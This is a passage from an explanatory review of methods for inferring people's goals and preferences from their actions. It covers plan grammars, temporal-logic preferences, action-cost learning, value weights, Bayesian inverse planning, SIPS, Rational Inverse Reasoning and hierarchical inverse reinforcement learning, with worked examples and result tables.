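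Suppose a commuter crosses a park every morning and then takes the train. The program turns the frequent pair *cross park, take train* into a task. The commuter may cross the park out of habit, because it is the quickest way to the station, or because they enjoy the trees. If a faster street opened, someone who only wanted a shortcut would switch to it, while someone who enjoyed the trees would keep crossing the park. If the park closed, the tree lover might take a long detour through another one.

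All three commuters produce the same pair of actions equally often, so the program gives them all the same task with the same probability. Nothing in the sequences would help it distinguish their reasons.

Some frequent pairs do not reflect the person's preferences. In the day-pass example, the first task the program invents is *get in, get out*, but nobody can get out of a train without first getting in. A planner could infer this from the actions' preconditions, but the program does not use them when it invents tasks.

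To tell these cases apart, a system needs more information from the person or stronger assumptions about how they choose. Researchers have tried both, using representations that avoid some of the grammar's limits.

### Temporal-logic preferences from labelled plans

One option is to have the user label plans as good or bad. Seimetz, Eifler and Hoffmann do this in *Learning Temporal Plan Preferences from Examples*, with the user focusing on one preference at a time. Their program then looks for a formula that is true of every good plan and false of every bad one.

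The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as *always*, *eventually* and *until* to describe how facts change over a sequence of states. It can express preferences such as "visit the market before the depot" or "never be on a plane while in Europe". Because it refers to states, it can include conditions that a plan grammar cannot. Forced moves and the number of airlines also make no difference, because a plan either satisfies a formula or doesn't.

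The program starts with the smallest formulas and increases the size until at least one fits all the labels. Size is the number of subformulas, so the rule about planes in Europe has size 5. If several formulas of the same size fit, the program shows them all to the user.

Seimetz and colleagues tested this on 1,284 combinations of a planning problem and a hidden formula representing the user's preference. They compared four ways of generating up to 50 plans to label. The best one produced both good and bad plans in only 659 cases, about half. When there were examples of both, the program usually recovered formulas of size 2 or 3, or equivalent ones. For larger formulas, it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases.

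The choice of plans was the main obstacle. When the researchers used the hidden formula to generate equal numbers of good and bad plans, the results improved greatly. On cases that three of the methods could all solve, the best of the three typically needed no more than ten labelled plans. But a real system would not know the formula in advance, and it could not rely on the user's past trips alone, because a travel record contains no plans labelled bad.

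A learned formula may not mean much to the user even if it is equivalent to their preference. In one transport problem, the hidden preference was that a package should be in a truck at some point or that the truck should visit a certain place. The program learned only the part about the package. The two formulas accept exactly the same plans in that problem, but someone reading the shorter one might not realise this, and the two could differ on another map.

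The method assumes that the user labels every plan correctly. It also records only whether a preference holds, not how much it matters. Seimetz and colleagues accept this second limitation because they want to help people see which of their preferences conflict, in situations where each is hard to quantify. An assistant choosing between two conflicting preferences would still need to know which was more important.

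### Soft constraints from pairwise choices

The user can choose between plans instead of labelling them. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates what a robot must do from how the user would like it done. When the robot sets a table, it already knows the hard constraint, which is to get the objects to the right places. Leaving the cupboards closed is a soft constraint, which it should satisfy if it can.

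The robot tries to learn three preferences: whether the cupboards and other storage should end up open or closed, how many of them the robot should operate, and in what order it should do its tasks. It shows the user ten pairs of simulated performances, and the user picks one from each pair or says they have no preference. A neural network then predicts all three preferences from the answers.

This representation can express a preference about quantity, such as opening as few cupboards as possible, without penalizing every repeated action. The user compares two performances directly, so how often similar ones occur also does not matter.

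A single answer can still be ambiguous. If the user prefers a performance in which the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before setting out the dishes, they may care about the cupboards, the order or both. Narcomey and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because asking about one preference at a time would take too many questions.

They tested the method with simulated users who followed the Boltzmann formula, and counted a prediction as correct only if all three preferences were right. They compared the networks with a simple method that picks at random from the preferences consistent with every answer:

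| Rationality parameter β | Best neural network | Random consistent choice |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 1 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 6% |

When users made no errors, the simple method was better than the networks, but it was right only 90% of the time, so ten perfect answers do not always determine three preferences. The networks were better when users made errors, but even the best network was wrong more than three quarters of the time at β = 1, which Narcomey and colleagues call a typical level. At that level, ten answers would include two or three errors if the costs of the two performances in each pair differed by 1.

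The method can only recover preferences from a list that the researchers have written. It gives all preferences on the list equal weight, so it cannot represent a user who cares much more about the order than about the cupboards. Narcomey and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

### Costs that make the observed plans optimal

Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, return to learning from observed plans without asking the person anything. They assume that people choose the plan whose actions have the lowest total cost. Their program takes each plan and the problem it solved (the possible actions, the starting state and the goal) and looks for action costs under which no alternative has a lower total cost than the observed plan. They suggest that a navigation tool could use such costs to learn which routes drivers prefer.

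This avoids the problem with forced moves, because the program compares each plan only with other ways of solving the same problem. A cost learned on one journey also applies to any other journey that uses the same road, whereas a grounded plan grammar would have to learn each journey separately.

But costs that satisfy the requirement may not exist. Morales and colleagues prove this with three connected places, A, B and C. Someone travels from A to B by way of C, and on another occasion from A to C by way of B. For both plans to be optimal, neither can cost more than the direct route:

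```
cost(A to C) + cost(C to B) ≤ cost(A to B)
cost(A to B) + cost(B to C) ≤ cost(A to C)
```

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives cost(C to B) + cost(B to C) ≤ 0, which is impossible because every action must cost at least 1.

Yet a person could make both trips, for example to have coffee in C on one day and visit a friend in B on another. The method cannot represent steps that are valued in this way. Morales and colleagues also show that a plan is never optimal if it would still work with some of its actions removed, because the shorter version always has a lower plan cost. A commuter's detour through a favourite park can be removed like this, so a plan that includes it is never optimal. For the same reason, the method cannot represent a walker who always wants to go another mile.

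The program therefore looks for costs that make as many of the observed plans optimal as possible. Morales and colleagues tested it in four planning domains, including Grid, where an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid, and Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails. For these two domains, the table gives the average share of plans that became optimal when the program considered up to 1,000 alternatives for each plan.

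| Observed plans | Grid, learned costs | Grid, every cost 1 | Barman, learned costs | Barman, every cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 27% | 100% | 17% |
| 100 | 49% | 46% | 65% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 8% | 6% |

With ten plans, the learned costs were much better than giving every action a cost of 1, but they made little or no difference with 1,000 plans. Morales and colleagues attribute this to larger sets containing more conflicts and more plans with redundant actions.

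These plans came from a planner that generated 100 different solutions to each problem, so they did not reflect any one person's preferences. Plans from someone with consistent preferences might conflict less. The experiment shows how well costs can fit a mixed set of plans but does not test whether the method recovers what a person wants.

Even a perfect fit loses information about how strongly someone prefers one plan to another. If the traveller with ten airlines and one bus always travels between the same two cities, all eleven plans can be optimal only if they have the same total cost. Equal costs stop the model from ranking the bus above the flights, but they also discard the fact that the traveller flies more often.

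### Values and their weights

The model itself could include the commuter's reasons for crossing the park. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with two levels. One level measures how well each action serves values such as efficiency, comfort and sustainability. The other weights each value by its importance to a particular person.

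They illustrate this with a choice between two car routes. Higher numbers are better:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver prefers the motorway because its large fuel savings outweigh the slower trip, even though efficiency has twice the weight. The weights depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them.

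The same weights can lead to different choices in different places. If trains are quick and comfortable in Europe but slow elsewhere, someone who values speed and comfort will take the train in Europe and fly on other continents. The model needs no separate rule for Europe, as long as the listed values include the reason for the difference. It can also represent someone who wants more of an activity, because an action can have a positive reward each time the person does it.

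In exchange, the method needs more input than a plan grammar. Someone has to list the values, and experts have to compare pairs of plans on each value, scoring how much better one is than the other. On efficiency, for instance, the score for the city route and the motorway would be 0.57, where 0.5 means the two are equal. The program learns the reward for each value from these comparisons, then infers a person's weights from their behaviour.

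Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a few comparisons can be enough in the best case. If the rewards are a weighted sum of three known features, four well-chosen plans are enough. Their experiments, however, used 7,000 comparisons per value for one problem and 10,000 for the other.

The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means and that people choose the plans with the highest weighted total. Weights cannot be negative, so the model cannot represent someone who prefers a less comfortable journey for its own sake.

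One test used simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The program recovered the weights they gave these two values to within 0.002. The researchers gave it the exact frequencies of the firefighters' actions instead of a sample of demonstrations, so the result does not show how many demonstrations it would need.

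The other test used simulated drivers on a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The program reproduced the drivers' choices perfectly, except where routes were tied, but some of the weights were wrong. For one driver, the results were as follows:

| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

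Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that driving on faster roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same routes. This driver gave no weight to sustainability, but the trips' average score on each value was within 0.002 of that for a driver who weighted all three values equally.

The error would matter if the city built a steep new road that was equally comfortable and saved one unit of time but used four more units of fuel. The new road would improve the driver's total by 0.67 under the true weights but reduce it by about 0.15 under the learned weights, so an assistant using the learned weights would advise against a road the driver would want to take.

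## Inferring goals by inverting a planner

A plan grammar cannot distinguish a commuter who takes a shortcut through the park from one who goes there for the trees. An observer with a map often could, by inferring from the route where the commuter was probably trying to go. If the park is ten minutes out of the way, the commuter probably wanted to be there, but if it lies on the shortest route to the station, crossing it is no evidence of whether they like the park.

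Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. A planner takes a goal and produces actions, and inverse planning works back from the actions to the goal that would have produced them. How often a plan occurs matters much less than it does for a grammar, and a single trip can be enough to identify the goal.

### Bayes' rule for goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

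The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would take the observed actions. The observer gets the likelihood from a model of planning. This model usually follows the Boltzmann formula, which makes an action more probable if it leaves a better route to the goal.

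Suppose a traveller stands in a street with a railway station at the east end and a bus station at the west end. A step towards the goal shortens the remaining walk by one step, and a step away lengthens it by one, so the two directions differ in value by 2. With β = 1, someone heading for the railway station steps east with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881, and someone heading for the bus station steps east with probability 0.119.

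If both goals are equally likely at first, two steps east have this effect:

| | Railway station: prior × likelihood | Bus station: prior × likelihood | New probability of railway station |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.4405 | 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.0595 | 0.4405 / 0.5 = 0.881 |
| Second step | 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.776 | 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.014 | 0.776 / 0.790 = 0.982 |

The probabilities after the first step serve as the priors for the second.

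The observer can set the prior from the traveller's habits. If this traveller takes the bus on nine trips out of ten, the railway station starts with a probability of 0.1. One step east raises it only to 0.45, but a second raises it to 0.86. The observer can still recognise an unusual trip when the habit is strong, but needs more evidence to do so.

If the traveller then takes one step west, the probability calculated with equal priors returns to 0.881. The calculation assumes that the goal never changes, so the step west cancels one of the steps east. A person watching might instead think that the traveller had changed their mind.

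### Comparing the models with people's judgements

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces this approach to work by Chris Baker and others in cognitive science, who wanted to explain how people understand one another's actions. The fullest early account, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), tested whether people's judgements follow Bayes' rule.

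In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. The researchers described the dot as an intelligent alien. The animation paused along the way, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the wall was solid and the dot took the same path, they rated A and B about equally likely. Participants therefore treated the route the dot could have taken as part of the evidence, just as rescaling uses rejected options.

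Baker and colleagues compared four models. One assumes a single fixed goal, another allows the goal to change along the way, and another allows one subgoal before the final goal. The simplest looks only at the latest move and picks the goal it points towards. In the second experiment, participants saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

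| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the changing-goal model matched people's judgments only slightly better than a model based on the latest move alone, because the two make the same predictions on most paths. They differ when the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier path is not, and in those cases people used the whole path.

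No model was best at every task, so the choice of possible goals matters as much as the use of Bayes' rule. That choice also affects how rational the agent appears, as measured by β. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. A model that cannot represent a change of goal has to treat the resulting turn as an error.

The third experiment is directly relevant to the commuter in the park. Participants saw up to four paths from different starting points to the same goal. When the paths kept bending through the same spot for no apparent reason, people inferred a subgoal there and expected the next path to pass through it too. Longer detours were stronger evidence of a subgoal, but people did not infer one when a wall explained the bend.

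In the street example, repeated detours are convincing evidence that a commuter wants to visit the park. Suppose a commuter heading only for the station takes the long way through the park with probability 0.119, and one who also wants to visit the park takes it with probability 0.881. If the prior probability of wanting to visit is 0.1, one detour raises it to 0.45 and two raise it to 0.86. If the park is on the shortest route, both kinds of commuter cross it equally often, so the probability stays at 0.1.

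A model with enough subgoals could explain every turn in any path, just as a grammar could memorise every training plan. Baker and colleagues prevent this by giving more complex goals a lower prior, so a subgoal has to explain enough of the path to be worth adding. Li and colleagues' plan grammar has no penalty for complexity.

These experiments measure agreement with people's judgments rather than accuracy, because the researchers designed the paths and there was no real traveller whose goals could be checked. This agreement is still useful for an assistant, which should ideally understand a person's actions at least as well as another person would.

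### Planners with a limited search

A standard inverse planner must compute the best action for each possible goal in every state it might encounter. This is easy in a small maze but impractical in a world with billions of states. The planner also doesn't account for mistakes people make because they haven't thought far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, address both problems with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It assumes that the person plans as follows:

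1. Choose a search budget at random, which limits how many states the search can explore. In the main experiments the average was 38.
2. Search from the current state, favouring states with a low estimated total cost. This is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess of the remaining distance to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, follow the partial plan to the last state the search selected, even if it is not the goal.
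4. Plan again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The randomness is in the planning. Once the simulated person has a plan, they carry it out faithfully, even if it is bad.

SIPS infers a goal by maintaining a set of hypotheses called particles, each with one possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As each action arrives, the algorithm extends a particle's plan only if the plan doesn't yet cover that step. It then compares the particle's predicted state with the observed one and adjusts the particle's weight. The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight.

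This makes the inferences change sharply. In the maze experiments, the algorithm allowed for little error in the observed position, so if a particle was wrong by one square, its weight fell by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that was right. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It can also bring back goals that it dropped too early, or replan from the point where a particle's prediction went wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these last two steps rejuvenation.

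### Learning from failed plans

In one maze, an agent wants one of three gems, and some of the gems are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In the example of a failed plan, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first of the doors to the blue gem. It needed two more keys from the bottom of the maze and can no longer reach the blue gem.

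SIPS's estimate of the goal is uncertain when the agent picks up the key. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent passes the red gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem as the agent approaches the blue gem's door. This inference holds even after the agent fails, because a planner with a small search budget could easily have made the same mistake. Opening the door brings the agent closer to the blue gem, and the search may stop before reaching the point where the key is needed elsewhere.

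A standard Boltzmann model gets this example wrong. It favours the red gem, partly because that gem is closer, and its probabilities stop changing once no gem is reachable. Another established method, plan recognition as planning, measures how much longer the agent's route is than the best route to each goal. After the failure there is no route to compare, so it again treats all three gems as equally likely.

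Backtracking causes a milder version of the same problem. In another maze, the agent takes one key, sets off towards the yellow gem, and then goes back for a second key it needs for the blue gem. SIPS switches to the blue gem as soon as the agent turns back. The Boltzmann model still favours the yellow gem, because it treats each step back as another random error.

In a small pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. SIPS's inferences correlated much more closely with their average judgements than the Boltzmann model's did (0.89 versus 0.51).

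For a larger test, the researchers generated efficient and inefficient paths in four domains. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step:

| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model with advance knowledge | SIPS, seconds | Boltzmann model, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
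| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Stacking blocks to spell words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance in the gem and server domains because its calculations had not converged. The version with advance knowledge could concentrate on the states in the test paths, which a real observer could not know beforehand, and it was more accurate than SIPS in every domain at this stage. A quarter of the way along the path, however, SIPS was more accurate in three of the four domains. Early accuracy matters because an assistant usually has to help before the person is close to finishing.

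So the main advantage of SIPS in this test was computational. The timings come from different computers and programming languages, but SIPS also visited fewer states. In the gem domain, it visited about 2,100 on average, compared with 250,000 for the ordinary Boltzmann model.

Plan recognition as planning was also more accurate than SIPS on efficient paths. Three quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the true goal first every time in all four domains, though it could take up to 30 times as long as SIPS. A slow, simple method is therefore a good choice when people plan well and nothing irreversible can happen.

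The table does not measure how well SIPS handles failed plans, because those results depend on rejuvenation, which the researchers left out of this test because it is slow and hard to tune. The inefficient paths also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes, which gave SIPS an advantage like the one the plan grammar had when the simulated users were plan grammars too.

A further test without this advantage used paths from five people. SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem domain and 73% in the word domain, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. This suggests that the algorithm does not need an exact model of how someone plans.

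### Goals that are not on a list

All the methods so far choose from a short list of goals that the researchers supplied, which real observers don't have. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the word task in which someone stacks lettered blocks and the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words are possible.

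Simulating a planner for every word would be slow. The 2024 algorithm, open-ended SIPS, instead guesses goals from the subgoals observed so far. If the agent puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, a model of common letter sequences may complete the word as *pink*. In a kitchen, a boiling kettle might suggest tea.

The algorithm then uses inverse planning to check the guess. If the agent next puts *t* on top of *p*, *pink* becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to remove the *t* before using the *p*. A method that only completes words would keep proposing *pink*, since the letters *ink* are still there.

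The letter model proposes some words more often than others, and the algorithm corrects for this when it weights a new guess. It divides the joint probability of the goal and the observed actions by the probability that the letter model would propose that word. Otherwise, a common word would count twice, once for being common and again for being proposed more often.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 scenarios with 100 participants, each of whom saw eight. Participants typed their guesses and could remove them as the stack grew. To compare the guesses, the researchers used a measure of overlap between probability distributions that is 1 when they are identical:

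| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Completing words only | 0.30–0.32 |
| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 0.33–0.36 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

Open-ended SIPS was closest to people when it used just two particles, which suggests that people consider only a few goals at once. Its advantage over the other methods was small overall, but clearer in scenarios like the *pink* example, where both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than word completion alone.

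Open-ended SIPS gave the true word an average probability of only 15–18%. The full search gave a similar result, so most of the uncertainty came from the task itself. An assistant facing this much uncertainty should keep track of several possible goals instead of acting on the most probable one.

The two families of methods could be combined, with a plan grammar proposing what the person might be trying to do and a planner testing whether their actions make sense for that goal. A plan grammar learns which actions and subtasks usually occur together, and open-ended SIPS uses this kind of information to propose goals. The 2020 paper on SIPS suggests something similar, with probabilistic grammars that represent hierarchies of goals and plans.

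### Inferring a task from a few demonstrations

Besides the final state, a robot learning a household task may have to know the order of the steps, which objects the task applies to, and what must remain true throughout. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents all of this as a short Python program. The program takes a scene as input and gives a planner the goals, subgoals and constraints for it.

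For example, a person might put a spatula and then a brush upright into a pot. The intended task could be to put all the utensils in the pot, upright and in order of size. A program for this task would also work in a kitchen with five different utensils, but a copy of the original movements would not.

In the Rational Inverse Reasoning method, a vision-language model (an AI model trained on images and text) receives one to three demonstrations and proposes programs that might describe the person's intention. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if the person had intended it. The vision-language model then uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

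The score depends on what else the person could have done. A detour counts as evidence for a subgoal if a direct route was available, as in Baker and colleagues' mazes. The score is also higher for explanations that make the details of the demonstration less coincidental. Suppose someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, and only one in 20 easy ways to move the mug keeps it upright. The demonstration is then about 20 times as probable under an explanation that requires the mug to stay upright as under one that doesn't. Three such demonstrations would be about 8,000 times as probable.

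Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving shapes around a table. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to one corner, and ten added conditions or counting. They compared it with a vision-language model that could revise its own answers but had no score from a planner. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene:

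| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Vision-language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Used on its own, the vision-language model improved very little with more demonstrations. It could suggest plausible intentions but was poor at using the extra evidence to choose between them.

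The researchers then tried four longer tasks with a real robot arm, using demonstrations of two to four minutes. With either one or three demonstrations, the method found a program equivalent to the intended task for three of the four tasks. The resulting plans were correct in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, plans based on three demonstrations were correct in 10% of new scenes, and none of the programs matched the intended task.

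These percentages leave out physical mistakes, such as dropping an object. They are also rough estimates because they come from only four tasks. A better vision-language model might depend less on the planner. The simulated tasks show the same advantage on a wider range of problems, which makes it more credible.

### What the planner adds and what it needs

The biggest advantage of inverse planning over a plan grammar is that an inferred goal still applies when the situation changes. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) had already used inverse planning to predict how an agent would act under new constraints. If the road to the station closes, an inverse planner given the closure can propose a detour the same day, while a grammar will keep proposing the old route until it has observed enough new trips. In Gold Miner, a planner could add the five moves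 that a new map required without treating them as evidence of what the user liked.

Failed plans are also evidence of a user's goals. Suppose a traveller walks to the station, finds all trains cancelled, and walks home. A grammar learned from data that includes this trip would encode that the traveller sometimes walks to the station and back. An assistant using inverse planning would infer that the traveller wanted to catch a train, and could offer to book a bus.

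In return, the system needs a good deal of information that a plan grammar can do without:

| Method | Model of the world | Source of possible goals | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' models | Map of the maze, possible moves and their costs | Marked places or squares on the map | Exact, with random errors in action |
| SIPS | Preconditions and effects of every action | A fixed list | Limited search with a rough estimate of distance |
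| Open-ended SIPS | The same | A dictionary and a model of letter sequences | Limited search |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning | A 3D reconstruction of the scene, or the simulator's own data | A vision-language model | A robot planner that can pick up, move and place objects |

Plan grammars need more observations because they lack this information. Li and colleagues used ten training plans for every task in the simulated user's grammar, while Rational Inverse Reasoning used at most three demonstrations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because someone had to build the planner and train the vision-language model first. But the same planner and model can serve many users, whereas each user has to provide their own demonstrations.

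Errors in this information can lead to confident mistakes. If the map omits a locked gate, a person's detour around it will look like evidence about their goal. If the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and one of them may receive a probability close to 1.

### Goals and ways of reaching them

Li and colleagues' program is given the traveller's top-level task and learns how they prefer to carry it out. Baker and colleagues' models instead assume that the agent prefers the shortest path, and infer where it is going. If a train and a bus both go to a city, knowing that someone wants to go there doesn't reveal which they would rather take.

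An inverse planner that assumes the wrong cost function can also mistake a preference for a goal. Suppose a fast railway line goes straight to the city, while a slow one follows the coast and stops at a resort on the way. A traveller who loves the sea takes the slow line to the city. If the planner's cost function includes only travel time, it might give this choice a probability of 0.119 for someone going to the city and 0.881 for someone going to the resort. With equal priors, it will assign an 88% probability to the resort being the traveller's destination, and an assistant might book a hotel there.

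Rational Inverse Reasoning can capture some preferences about how to do a task, such as the order of the steps and whether to keep a mug upright. As with temporal-logic formulas, a plan either meets these requirements or doesn't, so the method can't infer whether the person would accept a tilted mug to save a minute.

A system could instead treat each combination of a goal and a set of preferences as a separate hypothesis. With three destinations and four possible sets of preferences about time and scenery, it would plan for twelve hypotheses instead of three. One of them would be that the traveller is going to the city and enjoys the view, which correctly explains the slow train.

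If the assistant knows that the traveller's monthly trip is to visit a sister, it can change the destination when the sister moves. To choose between the train and the bus to her new home, it also has to know what the traveller likes about each.

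## Inferring rewards when the demonstrator plans hierarchically

A traveller who takes the coastal line may love the sea, or may know that line best. Cundy and Filan study the second possibility with a taxi driver whose workplace is next to a landmark, B. The driver knows the way to work by heart, so to reach B, the driver goes to work first and then one square west, even when there is a shorter route.

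A flat model, which treats every move as a separate choice, gets this driver's preferences wrong. It assumes that the driver compared the available moves at each junction and usually took the best one. Random error could explain one detour, but it is unlikely to explain the same detour on trip after trip. The model therefore assigns a higher reward to the streets on the detour, as if the driver liked them. An assistant that relied on this reward would send the driver down those streets on other trips too.

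### Choosing among options

Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL), assumes that people choose among options as well as single actions. An option consists of a policy to follow, a set of states in which the person can start it, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option *go to work* could start anywhere in the city and stop at the workplace. A single action counts as an option that stops after one step.

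The person chooses an option *o* in state *s* according to the Boltzmann formula:

P(o | s) = exp(β × Q(s, o)) / Σ (over available options o′) exp(β × Q(s, o′))

Q(s, o) is the total reward the person can expect from starting the option and then continuing to choose in the same noisy way, so it accounts for later mistakes. Cundy and Filan assume that people make fewer errors, or none, when carrying out an option than when choosing one. A driver who would take several wrong turns planning a long trip street by street may therefore do better to take the familiar road to work, even if it is longer.

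An observer sees the moves but not the options behind them. The likelihood therefore adds up every sequence of options that could have produced the moves:

P(actions | reward) = Σ (over option sequences) P(actions | sequence) × Π (over options in the sequence) P(o | s)

The factor P(actions | sequence) is the chance that the options in the sequence would produce exactly the observed moves. If the options involve no randomness, it is 1 if the sequence fits those moves and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior over reward functions.

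The sum resembles the sum over parses in a plan grammar. But a grammar's methods have fixed probabilities, while the probability of an option here depends on the reward and on where the person is.

### Four explanations of one detour

A small invented example shows how the sum works. The driver starts two squares south of B, and the workplace is just east of B:

```
B       Work
.       .
Start   .
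```

The driver goes east, north, north and west, although two moves north would have led to the same place. The driver has one multi-step option, *go to work*, which goes east and then north. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and β = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the values below ignore later mistakes and leave out moves off the grid.

| Option sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Go to work, west | 0.094 |
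| East, go to work, west | 0.031 |
| East, north, go to work, west | 0.010 |
| East, north, north, west | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.145 |

A flat model allows only the last sequence. Without *go to work* as an alternative to the single moves, that sequence has a probability of 0.025, so the detour is about six times as probable under the hierarchical model.

Now compare this with the hypothesis that the driver likes the eastern streets, so that the three squares on that side cost nothing to enter. If both hypotheses are equally likely at first, one trip has this effect:

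| Model | Probability of the route if all streets cost 1 | Probability of the route if the eastern streets are free | New probability that the driver likes the eastern streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.025 | 0.113 | 82% |
| Hierarchical | 0.145 | 0.353 | 71% |

In the hierarchical model, the detour is weaker evidence that the driver likes the streets along it, but it is still evidence, because the driver could have gone straight north and usually would on such a short trip. On a longer trip, planning each step leads to more mistakes, so the familiar option would be more attractive and the detour would reveal less about whether the driver likes those streets.

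### Results in the taxi world

Cundy and Filan tested BIHRL in a five-by-five grid where a taxi collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and takes them to their destination. A move normally has a penalty of 1, a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger has a penalty of 10, and a successful delivery has a reward of 20. Up to five squares have no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them. The program is given everything about the reward except which squares these are.

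Cundy and Filan put the number of possible reward functions at about 6.7 million, which matches the number of ordered lists of up to five squares. If the order doesn't matter, there are 68,406 such sets.

The demonstrations came from a simulated driver with two multi-step options. When BIHRL was given these options, it kept assigning high probability to the true reward as the number of trips increased to five. The flat model assigned the true reward less and less probability. More trips made its inference worse because the driver's options affected every trip in the same way, so the errors did not average out.

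In a harder test, the program had to infer the options as well as the reward. It could consider any set of up to three options, each leading by the shortest route to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. It repeatedly proposed a small change to the reward and the options, and tended to keep changes that explained the trips better. After five trips, BIHRL with the correct β gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat model gave it less than 0.03.

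This is a large difference, but the simulated driver planned exactly as BIHRL assumes, just as the simulated users in Li and colleagues' experiments were plan grammars. The harder test also allowed only 697 sets of options, so it shows that a program can infer someone's rewards without being given their exact options if it has good information about what kind of options they are.

### Predicting where Wikipedia players are going

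Cundy and Filan tested their program on records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Given the first part of a game, the program had to choose between the player's true target and a random article the same number of clicks away. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the model, players received a reward of 20 for reaching the target and −1 for every other click. The multi-step options led to the articles that appeared most often in the training games, such as *United States*, *Europe* and *Earth*. The model fit best with about 150 of these options. Cundy and Filan suggest that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly, and other topics much less well.

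With options, average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. This roughly matched an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but was below the best results from that earlier research, which used hand-designed features.

The improvement is modest, and it may not come entirely from hierarchical planning. Because Cundy and Filan chose the options by popularity, the hierarchical model also included information about which pages players tend to visit. A flat model with a bonus for popular pages would be a useful comparison, since it might predict some of the same clicks without assuming that players plan in stages.

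The test also provides little evidence about inferring preferences in a broader sense, because every player wants to reach the assigned target quickly and the program only has to identify that target. It doesn't have to infer whether someone passed through *Europe* because they liked the article or because they knew the way from there.

### Why the calculation becomes expensive

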